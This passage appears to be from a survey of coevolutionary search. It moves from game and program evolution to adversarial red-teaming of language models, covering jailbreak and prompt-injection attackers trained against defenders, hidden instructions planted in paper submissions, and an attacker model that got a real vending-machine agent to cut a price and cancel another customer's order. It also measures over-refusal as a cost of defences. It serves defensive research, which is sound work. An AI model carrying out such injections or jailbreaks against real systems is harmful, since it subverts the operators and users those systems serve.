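The population's average θ can also rise without any new prompt being better than the best original. If the original prompts score between 0.2 and 0.6 against the panel, discarding the weak ones can push the average towards 0.6. Chong and colleagues therefore counted a run as successful only if its final average beat the best original prompt. Every run that kept the old prompt and appended material from a rival's play met this standard, and no run in which the model rewrote whole prompts did. The experiment covered only one small model and one task.

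### Five ways to stop improving

In **disengagement**, one population beats the other so thoroughly that selection can't distinguish between the members of either. Suppose a candidate passes a test whenever its strength is at least the test's difficulty. If the candidates have strengths of 3, 4 and 5 and every test has a difficulty of 8 or more, all the candidates score 0 and every test gets a perfect score for failing them all. The strongest candidate is then no more likely to reproduce than the weakest, and the same is true of the tests. Both populations drift at random until some candidate happens to pass a test again.

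**Cycling** happens when no strategy beats all the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, a small filter might be able to block role play or disguised text, but not both. When most filters block role play, attacks that use disguised text spread. Selection then favours filters that block disguised text, so role play starts working again. The search returns to where it began, even though every change was an improvement against the opponents of the time.

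**Forgetting** is the loss of an ability that no current opponent tests. Once every candidate passes a test, that test receives no fitness and disappears. After that, a mutation that destroys the ability to pass the test doesn't lower a candidate's fitness and may spread through the population. Cycling involves repeated forgetting, but a population can also lose an ability once and never regain it.

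**Over-specialisation** happens when candidates become good only at what their current opponents test. An over-specialised champion may lose easily to an unfamiliar kind of opponent. Sato and Arita, in *Application of Fitness Sharing to Focusing on Coevolutionary Algorithms*, link over-specialisation to how well opponents probe each other's weak points. De Jong and Pollack's candidates over-specialised when all the surviving tests checked the same number.

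**Mediocre stable states** are the coevolutionary version of a local optimum. An ordinary search gets stuck when every small change makes a candidate worse. Coevolution often escapes because the opponents change and the old optimum stops being one. But suppose candidates pass 60% of the tests, every small change to a candidate lowers that figure, and every small change to a test raises it. Selection then rejects every small change on both sides, even if much better candidates exist a few changes away.

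### Fitness sharing, varied opponents and memory

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew developed several remedies in the 1990s. One of them, competitive fitness sharing, gives a candidate more credit for passing tests that few others pass:

F(s) = Σ 1/N(t), over all tests t that candidate s passes

N(t) is the number of candidates that pass test t. In this invented example with three attacks, three similar filters block the same two attacks, and a fourth filter blocks only the remaining one.

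| Filter | Role play | Slang | Disguised text | Plain score | Shared fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | blocks | blocks | fails | 2 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67 |
| X | blocks | blocks | fails | 2 | 0.67 |
| Y | blocks | blocks | fails | 2 | 0.67 |
| Z | fails | fails | blocks | 1 | 1 |

Z is the weakest filter by plain score, but if it dies out, the population loses its only defence against disguised text. Fitness sharing makes Z the fittest filter, though its advantage shrinks as it spreads. If a copy of Z replaces Y, the two Zs score 0.5 each and W and X score 1 each, so selection starts to favour W and X again.

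Like counting distinctions, sharing can't recognise a bad test.

Fitness sharing also does nothing for abilities that no current opponent tests, so the choice of opponents matters. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* lists several ways to pair players. In a population of 100, playing every pair takes 4,950 matches, while playing everyone against the previous best takes 100. Players that meet only the previous best can still overfit to that opponent, although the paper argues that competition removes the danger of overfitting to a fixed expert because every fitness test is different. Rosin and Belew compromised by sampling a few opponents that together beat as many different players as possible.

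A hall of fame guards against forgetting by keeping the best member of each past generation as an additional opponent. The computation this requires grows with the length of the run unless the search uses only a sample of the stored members. Old members also dilute the influence of new ones. With 50 equally weighted members, the newest accounts for only 2% of the score. Archives like de Jong and Pollack's are more selective, because they keep tests based on how they distinguish between candidates rather than whether they were once the best. Neither method adds tests that the search never found, so over-specialisation and mediocre stable states can persist.

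Cartlidge developed "reduced virulence" to counter disengagement. A test that defeats every candidate gets less than the full reward, so the fittest tests are hard ones that some candidates still pass. In his experiments, this kept the two sides engaged on both simple and complex problems and did better than the existing alternatives. It also reduced over-specialisation and mediocre stability when combined with methods that maintain diversity.

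### What the DIAGONAL theorem proves

Lehre and Lin (2024), in *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution*, prove that coevolution can quickly solve a problem on which a comparable ordinary algorithm fails. The problem, called DIAGONAL, closely resembles the example with strength and difficulty. A candidate x and a test y are both strings of n bits, and |x| is the number of ones in x:

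DIAGONAL(x, y) = 1 if |y| ≤ |x|, and 0 otherwise

The hardest test is all ones, and only an all-ones candidate passes it. The search has to find this pair, or a pair with fewer than εn zeros between them.

The ordinary algorithm treats x and y as one long string. In each generation it makes λ mutated copies and keeps one with the highest outcome. Once it has a pair in which the candidate passes, the outcome is already at its maximum of 1, so the algorithm moves at random among all such pairs. Lehre and Lin prove that for any ε below 1/4 the algorithm almost certainly needs exponentially many steps in n.

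The coevolutionary algorithm changes x and y in turn. Suppose x has 40 ones and y has 42. The algorithm keeps a child of x with at least 42 ones, since only those children pass. It then mutates y and keeps a child with more ones than the new x. The two strings repeatedly overtake each other on the way to the solution.

This works as long as neither side gets too far ahead. If y suddenly had 60 ones, all of x's children would probably fail and the search would disengage. The theorem prevents this with a low mutation rate and a large number of children. Each bit flips with probability χ/n, where χ is a constant below 1, and the number of children must satisfy

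λ ≥ (264(2 − ε)n)^(4/(1−χ))

The search also has to start from all-zero strings and return to them at regular intervals. It then needs at most 24(2 − ε)λn evaluations on average, which is polynomial in n.

The formula is polynomial, but it still requires an impractical number of children per generation, about 4 × 10³⁷ for n = 100, χ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The algorithm does much better in practice. Lehre and Lin ran it from random starts with up to 1,000 bits and only as many children as bits, and the number of evaluations grew roughly in proportion to λn. They acknowledge their bound is probably too pessimistic.

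The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to other problems. DIAGONAL has a single scale of difficulty and no random outcomes, so cycling and over-specialisation can't occur. The ordinary algorithm also had an unusually unhelpful objective, which didn't reward it for making the test harder. A tester could run each candidate on n fixed tests, one for each possible number of ones from 1 to n. The candidate's score would then equal |x|, which an ordinary algorithm could easily improve one bit at a time. The theorem therefore shows that coevolution can find a direction for improvement from pass-fail results, but not that it outperforms a well-graded set of fixed tests.

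### Evolving programs that fight their predecessors

Core War, a programming game from 1984, is a much richer contest. Programs called warriors share one circular memory, usually 8,000 cells long, and try to make each other crash. Because the memory doesn't separate code from data, a warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions or copy and modify its own.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and mutate warriors. Each round evolves one new champion against the earlier ones, which never change:

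w_t = arg max_w E[ Fitness(w; w₀, …, w_{t−1}) ]

The earlier champions form a hall of fame, and every member competes. Each round runs a MAP-Elites search with a grid based on how many threads a warrior starts and how much memory it uses.

A battle between N warriors distributes N units of fitness evenly over its duration, shared at each moment by the warriors still running. If one of two warriors crashes a quarter of the way through, it scores 0.25 and the survivor scores 1.75. Scores are averaged over 20 battles with random starting positions.

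Kumar and colleagues first ran one round of evolution, with up to 1,000 iterations, against each of 294 warriors written by people. Between them, the evolved warriors defeated or tied with 96.3% of the human warriors, but a single evolved warrior did so against only 27.9% on average, so most were over-specialised. A single warrior that the model wrote without any search defeated only 1.7% of the human warriors on average, and a set of eight defeated 22.1% between them. Comparing 96.3% with 22.1% exaggerates the benefit of evolution, because the first figure comes from 294 separate searches and the second from only eight attempts.

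They then ran many rounds starting from 96 different human warriors, varying the history length K, the number of recent champions each new warrior had to face. They measured a champion's generality as the share of an outside panel of 317 human warriors that it defeated or tied.

Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length. The champions of separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, though not in source code. Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by each champion's scores against the 317 human warriors. The convergence in behaviour was weak and visible only across many runs, and some of it may have arisen because strong warriors beat the same weak opponents.

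Increasing K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of cycles by 77%. A cycle is a set of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. This drop is partly a direct result of the training, because a warrior evolved to beat all its recent predecessors is less likely to lose to one of them.

Generality is the more independent measure, and it improved even when each warrior faced only the previous champion, so progress didn't require a long list of opponents. But these runs still drew on earlier rounds, because each round's starting population included all the earlier champions.

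Diversity within each round also mattered. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the MAP-Elites grid with a single cell, the search found worse warriors, especially in later rounds. One of the best warriors from the full method defeated about 80% of the human-written warriors.

Measuring a warrior's generality takes thousands of battles. A simple linear model that predicted generality from source code alone explained about 46% of the variation. This might be enough to discard weak warriors before running any battles, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the battles.

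### Changing the evaluator during the search

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolved programs to play capture-the-flag between two teams of three boats. A language model rewrote whole strategy programs of 500 to 1,700 lines, starting from four written by people. Their system, FAMOU, adds three things to this search.

1. **An evolving evaluator.** Each new champion joins the pool of opponents with a high weight, much as in a hall of fame.
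2. **Deeper evaluation.** The search ranks programs on three games per opponent but confirms champions on 20. In a preliminary test, three-game scores had almost no relationship with scores from 20 to 40 games (a rank correlation of 0.11).
3. **Weakness pressure.** The search finds the opponent against which the champion has the lowest win rate, doubles that opponent's weight w, and multiplies every other weight by (1 − 2w)/(1 − w) so that the total remains 1.

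Suppose the champion faces five opponents, each with a weight of 0.2, and wins 90% of its games against four of them and 10% against the fifth. Its fitness is 0.74. Weakness pressure doubles the fifth opponent's weight to 0.4 and lowers the others to 0.15, which reduces the champion's fitness to 0.58 although the champion hasn't changed. A second doubling would raise the fifth opponent's weight to 0.8, which encourages over-specialisation, and a third would push it above 1, so the weight needs a cap.

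These changes mean that fitness scores from different points in a run can't be compared, so Li and colleagues measured progress against a fixed benchmark of ten opponents. Five were in the original opponent pool, and the search never used the other five. They compared their system with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which also evolve code with language models but don't change their evaluators. They ran every system three times with each of two language models, for 400 iterations per run.

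| System and model | Combined score | Win rate, all ten opponents | Win rate, five unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.526 ± 0.075 | 68% | 62% |
| FAMOU, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.505 ± 0.108 | 65% | 53% |
| ShinkaEvolve, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.437 ± 0.028 | 56% | 34% |
| ShinkaEvolve, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.319 ± 0.139 | 43% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.382 ± 0.046 | 50% | 31% |
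| OpenEvolve, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.257 ± 0.025 | 36% | 26% |

The combined score gives 70% weight to the win rate and 30% to the winning margin, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over the three runs. With DeepSeek, FAMOU's combined score is 0.089 higher than ShinkaEvolve's, not much more than the variation between FAMOU's own runs. The result for unseen opponents is much clearer. ShinkaEvolve won slightly more games than FAMOU against familiar opponents (78% vs. 74%), but its win rate fell to 34% against unseen ones. Over-specialisation to a fixed evaluator would produce this pattern.

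The systems ran for the same number of iterations, but FAMOU played more games to evaluate its champions, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

In an experiment with Gemini, Li and colleagues also removed each addition in turn. The full system scored 0.521. Without the evolving evaluator it scored 0.450 (p = 0.084), without weakness pressure 0.424 (p = 0.160), and without deeper evaluation 0.385 (p = 0.002). Removing all three gave a score of 0.432 (p = 0.020), which is better than removing only deeper evaluation, possibly because the other two additions do harm when they rely on unreliable scores.

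But each reduced version ran only once, and Li and colleagues call the results suggestive. The p-values compare win rates against the ten opponents, so they can show only whether two particular programs differ. Testing whether one search method reliably produces better programs would take repeated runs. The full system's three runs with Gemini had a standard deviation of 0.108, so gaps of 0.07 to 0.14 between single runs could easily be due to chance.

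Outside the experiment, a FAMOU program came first in a 2026 competition with physical boats and third in the competition's simulated version. These results are good evidence that the program plays well against other people's strategies, but they don't show which additions helped.

With DeepSeek, OpenEvolve's evolved programs did better than ShinkaEvolve's in direct matches, even though they had lower benchmark scores. So even a fixed panel gives a ranking that depends partly on which opponents it includes.

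### From games to language models

*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Moskal and colleagues, 2025) compares evolving one side with evolving both in a simulated cyber-security contest. It tests two ways of representing the agents' controllers and several algorithms, one of which uses a language model for mutation. When only one side evolved, its performance reached higher peaks and stayed high for longer. When both evolved, each side's performance fluctuated, with lower highs and less severe lows. An opponent that never adapts is easier to exploit, so the higher peaks don't show that evolving one side produces stronger agents. To compare the agents themselves, a tester would have to run both kinds against the same outside opponents.

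The same caution applies to language models. A defender's high score against a fixed set of attacks may reflect over-specialisation to those attacks, and a falling score during coevolution may only mean that the attacks have improved. Outside panels, stored opponents and repeated evaluation of the best members, which are used in games, could be applied directly to model testing.

*Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's summary of its Core War research, suggests that similar algorithms could help automate tests of real systems before release. This is plausible, but the Core War experiments don't test it. Kumar and colleagues could run 96 lineages for many rounds because a warrior is a short program and battles need no human judgement. Retraining a language model every round would take far more computation, so a tester might be able to run only one or two lineages for a few rounds, too few to detect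 a trend as weak as the convergence in Core War.

Games also have reliable rules for deciding who won, whereas a judge of a language model's answers may wrongly mark a harmless one as unsafe. A hall of fame could then keep the misjudged prompt for the rest of the run. Weakness pressure would make this worse, because the defender would seem to do badly on that prompt and the search would keep increasing the prompt's weight.

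Samvelyan and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2-chat 7B provides part of a table of matches between generations. The old prompts almost never worked on the fine-tuned model, but prompts from a new search against it often did. To complete the table, we would need the new prompts' success rate on the original model. If they almost always succeeded there, the second search probably found stronger attacks in general. A much lower rate would suggest that they mainly exploit weaknesses of the fine-tuned model.

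## Attackers and defenders that adapt to each other

Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B once and then searched it once more. Repeating those two steps gives the basic loop of attack and defence:

```
archive <- empty
repeat for a set number of rounds:
    attacks   <- search against the current defender
    successes <- attacks that a judge or a program confirms
    archive   <- archive + successes
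    defender  <- update using the archive and ordinary requests
return the defender and the archive
```

Most systems update the defender by training it on safe responses to the attacks that succeeded against it. The training data also includes ordinary requests so that the defender doesn't learn to refuse everything. A developer who can't change the model's weights can instead use the successful attacks to write rules, such as a filter or an extra instruction.

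Some of these systems deal with jailbreaks and others with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in something a model reads. An indirect injection is in outside material that the model opens during a task, such as a web page or an email. A direct injection is part of the conversation and is meant to override higher-priority instructions.

### The minimax objective

In its ideal form, the loop looks for the defender D whose worst case is least bad:

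min_D { E_o [ max_{a ∈ S(o)} J(D(a), o) ] + λ · E_b [ C(D(b), b) ] }

Here o is a harmful goal, S(o) is the set of attacks allowed for that goal, and J is 1 if the defender's response achieves the goal and 0 if not. The second term is the average penalty C for unhelpful answers to ordinary requests b, weighted by λ. Without this term, a model that refused every request would be a perfect solution.

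No loop can calculate the inner maximum, because S(o) contains far too many attacks to try. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, present a training method called AdvGRPO, in which the defender maximises

E_o [ 1 − A(D's response to the current attacker, o) ] + E_b [ H(D's response, b) ]

A measures how far the response serves the harmful goal, and H measures how helpful a response to an ordinary request is. The current attacker replaces the worst attack.

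This invented example shows the difference. Each number is the chance that an attack succeeds.

| Attack | Original defender | After first update | After second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, found in round 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q, found in round 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| R, never found | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Worst attack found so far | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| True worst attack | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The developer sees the worst known attack fall from 0.8 to 0.1, while the true worst case falls only to 0.6. A finite loop therefore produces a defender that resists the attacks in its archive. It also gives a lower limit, but no upper limit, on how badly that defender can fail. The loop may also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

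Minimax also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, which usually isn't true when the defender is also rewarded for being useful. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) rewards an attacker for a successful injection and a defender for finishing the user's task safely. The two rewards add up to 0 if a valid attack succeeds, 1.05 if it fails and the defender finishes the task, and −0.15 if it fails but the task remains unfinished. Because the total varies, the guarantee that a Nash equilibrium gives in a zero-sum game doesn't carry over.

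### Evolving prompts or training an attacker

The attacking side can change in two ways. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (CEMMA) evolves a population of prompts but keeps the language model that rewrites them fixed. AdvGRPO and CoER instead use reinforcement learning to change the attacking model's weights.

An evolved population is easy to inspect, store and replay against another model, but each new target needs a new search. A trained attacker can write an attack for an unfamiliar case immediately. But its skill is stored in its weights, so further training can erase an old strategy unless the developer saves earlier versions.

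*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tree of attacks and uses the results so far to choose which branch to extend. Each branch's success count carries over from round to round while the defender changes, so the count can include successes against earlier versions of the defender.

| System | What changes on the attacking side | What changes on the defending side |
|---|---|---|
| CEMMA | A population of prompts | Weights, by fine-tuning on an archive |
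| CoDeL | A tree of attacks | Weights, by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning |
| AdvGRPO | Weights, by reinforcement learning | Weights, by reinforcement learning |
| CoER | Weights, by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning | Weights, by reinforcement learning and then imitation of stronger models |

### Coevolution with an evolving population

CEMMA tests models that accept both images and text. Each member of its population consists of an image, a text prompt and a harmful goal. Only the text evolves. The system has three operators, and a language model carries out each of them:

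- **Mutation** rewrites a successful prompt while keeping its goal and its connection to the image.
- **Crossover** takes the structure of a successful prompt and applies it to a failed one, which keeps its own goal.
- **Differential evolution** compares a success with a failure, describes the difference, and makes the same change to a third prompt.

The last operator adapts a method from numerical optimisation, which adds the difference between two members to a third.

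A judge scores the model's answer using only the answer and the intended goal. It gives a special score to answers unrelated to the goal, so prompts can't gain fitness by drifting towards an easier goal. The children replace the whole population, and successful parents remain only in the archive.

In the first experiment, populations of 60 prompts evolved for five generations against a fixed defender, Qwen-VL-Plus. The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded on two benchmarks in each attacker's best generation.

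| Model that rewrites the prompts | SafeBench | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompts) | 38.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 75.9% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.7% | 56.9% |

Every attacker improved substantially on the starting prompts, but the ranking of the attackers is less certain. With 60 prompts, a rate near 70% has a standard error of about six percentage points, and choosing the best generation favours lucky results. Qwen3-Max also judged every run, including the one in which it wrote the attacks.

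With mutation alone, the prompts soon stopped improving. When prompts evolved only with others from the same family of attack, each family stayed close to its original success rate. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from spreading the structure of the strongest starting prompts to the weaker ones, rather than from discovering new kinds of attack.

In the second experiment, the defender could change too. The experiment ran for three rounds of 20 prompts each, so the archive can have held at most 60 successes. The CEMMA paper compares the result with fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, using attacks it describes as outside the training distribution.

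| Model and test | Original | Fixed dataset | Coevolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MML-WR | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, QR | 73.3% | 6.2% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard | 66.7% | 39.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MML-WR | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, QR | 10.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VLGuard | 17.9% | 13.2% | 5.1% |

Two of these three tests resembled attacks used in training. QR attacks were among the starting prompts, though with requests from another benchmark, and MML-WR is closely related to another family used there. VLGuard is the best test of the three, and the coevolved models did only slightly better on it than the conventionally trained ones. Its percentages fit a set of 38 or 39 examples, which would mean that LLaVA failed on 13 after coevolution and 15 after conventional training, while Qwen failed on 2 and 5.

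All of these are fixed test sets. The experiment ends with an update to the defender, with no new evolutionary search against the finished model. Such a search was the harder test in the Rainbow Teaming experiment.

### How attackers become narrow

Trained attackers often settle on a few approaches, even though a defender that adapts should push them towards new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO "tends to collapse onto a narrow set of framings", which they attribute to the way the attacker learns.

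AdvGRPO is based on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several attacks for the same goal and compares them with each other. If attack g earns reward r_g, and the group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the training signal is

(r_g − μ) / σ

The method makes attacks that score above the group's average more likely. Once one approach works reliably, it keeps reinforcing that approach and offers no extra reward for finding another that works equally well.

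Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three attackers for 200 steps against a fixed target, GPT-4.1, and sampled eight attacks for each goal. The ordinary attacker succeeded on 84% of attempts but used almost the same approach every time. A bonus for less predictable wording made the attacks slightly more varied in meaning (a distance score of 0.34 instead of 0.30) and lowered the success rate to 73%. A more elaborate method for controlling randomness changed neither result. Both methods affect word choice, but the attacks lacked variety in their strategy.

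This controlled test had no adapting defender, so it shows that attacks can narrow without joint training, but not how much an adapting defender would reduce the narrowing. In the joint runs, Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training risked overfitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks.

The formula also shows why this kind of training can disengage. If every attack in a group fails, σ is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group. When both models started untrained, the defender dominated, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Training the attacker alone first gave it a head start. Adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak set succeeded against the final defender 22% of the time with this step and 32% without it, although the results without it varied widely across the three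 runs.

A more varied set of opponents may help. CoER keeps earlier versions of both models and mixes them with the current ones, much like a hall of fame. Before the final stage of training, this raised the share of tasks that the defender completed safely under attack from 51.7% to 54.1%. Keeping old versions of only one model gave 52.2% or 52.7%, depending on the side. The gain is small and comes from a single run of each setup.

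### Adaptive training against a fixed set of attacks

A defender that trains for several rounds should be compared with one that trains once on a fixed set of attacks. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a model that reviews scientific papers. The attacker hides instructions in a submission and is rewarded according to how much the paper's score rises. The reviewing model learns to prefer the review it wrote for the clean version of the same paper. The defender used for comparison trains once, on attacks from the first round.

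The table shows how often each reviewer made the wrong decision under attack from three different models.

| Attacking model | Bad papers accepted: no defence | Bad papers accepted: fixed set | Bad papers accepted: repeated rounds | Good papers rejected: fixed set | Good papers rejected: repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 40.5% | 38.2% | 37.5% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 46.6% | 45.3% | 28.2% | 21.6% |
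| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.6% | 40.6% | 37.0% | 30.4% | 34.4% |

Repeated training rounds reduced wrongful acceptances by only 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the fixed set. They also increased wrongful rejections by four points against the Llama attacker. Attacks still considerably raised the repeatedly trained reviewer's acceptance rate for bad papers, which was 29.5% without an attack.

Xin and colleagues put more weight on how well the scores agree with those of human reviewers. Under attack, their reviewer's rank correlation with human scores was 0.39 to 0.41, compared with 0.34 to 0.35 after training on the fixed set. But its correlation on clean papers was also higher than the original reviewer's (0.39 versus 0.37), so part of the improvement may come from better reviewing in general. Repeated rounds also involve more training and more attacks, so it is unclear from this comparison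 how much of the difference comes from adapting.

CoER reports a second comparison, on a 9-billion-parameter model that uses tools. Indirect injections succeeded in 41.3% of 1,187 test cases against the original model. Reinforcement learning against fixed attacks lowered this to 31.0%, and joint training with an adapting attacker lowered it to 25.8%.

The success rate then fell to 0.2% in a final stage, in which the defender imitated two stronger models that had completed tasks safely under attack from the coevolved attackers. A program had checked both the safety and the result. To find out what coevolution contributed to this stage, Zhang and colleagues varied the starting model and the source of the attacks separately, keeping the amount of data the same.

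| Starting model | Examples collected under fixed attacks | Examples collected under coevolved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Coevolved | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Imitating stronger models brings the largest single improvement, from 41% to 15%, without coevolution. Coevolution then helps by providing a better starting model and by producing attacks that lead to more useful examples. These two effects are better evidence for coevolution than a comparison of the first and last figures.

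CoDeL reports a similar overall improvement. Its tree search favours attacks that succeed and take the defender longest to act on. Reinforcement learning then rewards the defender for rejecting the injection while continuing the task. Across three benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from 36.4% to 4.2%. The defender completed 83% of tasks under attack, compared with 60% for the best competing defence.

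### Self-play at large scale

The largest system of this kind is GPT-Red, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026. It uses self-play reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. It has no population of prompts and no crossover, so it counts as coevolution only in the broad sense that both sides change.

In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), each training step pairs the attacker with one defender and one scenario. The attacker controls a limited part of what the defender reads, such as a single search result. It can test attacks on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if its final attack succeeds, but nothing if that attack breaks the scenario's rules. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and for finishing its original task. The training used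 about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often narrowed to a few strategies, as in AdvGRPO. Training against many defenders encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against nine fixed defenders. They tried each attack that beat one defender on the other eight, and many didn't transfer.

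They also matched attackers against defenders from different stages of a smaller self-play run. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. This suggests that the attacker was improving overall rather than cycling through the same strategies.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the system with human testers on a copy of a public competition in indirect prompt injection. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model, and the scenarios differed from those used in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

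Some of that gap comes from access to the target rather than from self-play. GPT-5.5 with no special training did about as well as the human testers when it had to write an attack without trying it out, and much better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't consider.

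GPT-Red also worked outside the test environment. It practised on a simulation of an AI system that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then achieved all three assigned goals against the real system, including cutting a price and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to produce training data for GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. GPT-Red had completed its training before GPT-5.6 was trained on its attacks, so this figure measures resistance to an attacker that could not adapt to the new model.

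### Resistance to other attackers

A defender that resists its training attacker may have learned to recognise malicious instructions in general, or only the kind that this attacker writes. Testing it against other attacks can help show which. For each defender, the table compares familiar tests with the outside test on which it had the smallest relative improvement.

| Defender | Test close to training: before and after | Outside test: before and after |
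|---|---|---|
| CoER | Adaptive injections: 41.3% to 0.2% | AgentLAB: 37.4% to 14.1% |
| CEMMA (LLaVA) | Three attack families from training: 89–100% to 0–10% | VLGuard: 66.7% to 34.2% |
| AdvGRPO (larger attacker) | HarmBench: 18.8% to 4.7% | DAN jailbreaks: 39.3% to 24.0% |

In each case, some of the protection carried over, but much less than one would expect from the familiar test. Results on other outside tests were better. For instance, CoER's defender failed on none of the basic attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker's lack of variety may explain the weak result on the human-written jailbreaks in DAN, but they didn't test this by training with more varied attacks.

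The final stage of CoER's training helped far less against attacks from a different model than the one CoER's attackers were built on. It reduced failures from 25.8% to 0.2% on CoER's own test, but only from 15.8% to 14.1% on AgentLAB, where the attacks came from GPT-5.4.

Zhang and colleagues attacked the finished defender again, a fresh test that CEMMA lacks. They continued training one of the coevolved attackers against it, and the attacker's success rate never rose above 0.6% of the cases in which an injection reached the defender. But the defender had already faced the original attacker indirectly, so the new one may have kept to familiar kinds of attack.

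GPT-5.6 shows the same pattern. Wallace and colleagues held back the strongest GPT-Red attacks, several datasets and all of agentic coding, in which a model works with files and software tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every group and 89% in the group where it did best. It therefore failed on at least 11% of the attacks in each group, compared with 0.05% of the direct injections, although the tests were deliberately difficult and scoring errors account for some of the failures.

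GPT-5.6 did better when GPT-Red made new indirect attacks and could try them out first. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the public competition, but people wrote those attacks for earlier models, and a person attacking GPT-5.6 directly could adapt to it.

Less conspicuous versions of known attacks can also defeat a defence. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 attacks from a standard benchmark without changing their goals or where they appeared. One defence let through four of the original attacks and 26 of the rewritten ones. For two others, successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 and from 7 to 16. None of these defences came from coevolution, but the result shows that a defence with a low failure rate on one set of attacks can fail much more often on another set with the same goals.

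In CoER's experiments, one attempt per case succeeded in 0.25% of cases, while eight attempts, two from each of four attackers, succeeded at least once in 5%. Eight independent attempts at the original rate would have succeeded at least once in only about 2% of cases, so the additional attackers probably found weaknesses that the first one missed.

### The cost in refusals and usefulness

A defence can achieve a low attack success rate by blocking almost everything, so that rate means little without a measure of what happens to ordinary requests. Xin and colleagues tested an existing filter, PromptGuard 2, which let only 10.6% of bad papers through but rejected 88.1% of the good ones.

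CEMMA's Qwen model, fine-tuned through coevolution, refused none of the harmless test requests, compared with 2.5% for the original. Adding a defensive instruction to the original model lowered its attack success rate to 2.5%, matching the coevolved model, but made it refuse 20% of harmless requests. Coevolution therefore had an advantage over the added instruction, but not over fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, which also led to no refusals. The test was easy for both fine-tuned models because the harmless requests came from the same dataset as their ordinary training examples.

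AdvGRPO had a clearer drawback. Training against the larger attacker made the defender more robust, but the share of harmless, jailbreak-like prompts it answered fell from 99.2% to 88.8%. With the smaller attacker, the share was 95.6%. Knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed with either attacker, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the extra refusals.

Counting refusals isn't enough to evaluate a model that carries out tasks, because the model can also abandon a task or complete it badly. CoER's main measure is the share of tasks that the defender completes while resisting attacks, which rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. Without attacks, the defender completed 80.5% of tasks, slightly more than the original model's 77.9%, so it didn't become more resistant by completing fewer tasks. Some of the added skill may have come from the stronger models it imitated, however.

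OpenAI says that this training did not affect GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities and that the company tested the model for unnecessary refusals. Its announcement gives no figures for either claim, so readers can't compare the training's side effects with those measured in the smaller models.

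## Evolving programs and their tests together

Running a program shows what it returns but not what it should have returned, so programs may be harder to check than they seem, even though a computer can run them and can't run a chat model's answers.

Suppose a developer has a written description of a function but no tests. A language model can write both the function and some unit tests, but it has to work out each expected output from the description, which it may misinterpret. This is the oracle problem for generated tests. When a program fails a test, either the program or the test may be wrong, and both may be wrong even when the program passes.

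Language models often write incorrect tests. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked the tests that the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote for several sets of programming problems. About 73% were correct on MBPP, where the problems are fairly simple, but only 28% were correct on the harder LiveBench.

### A specification as the oracle

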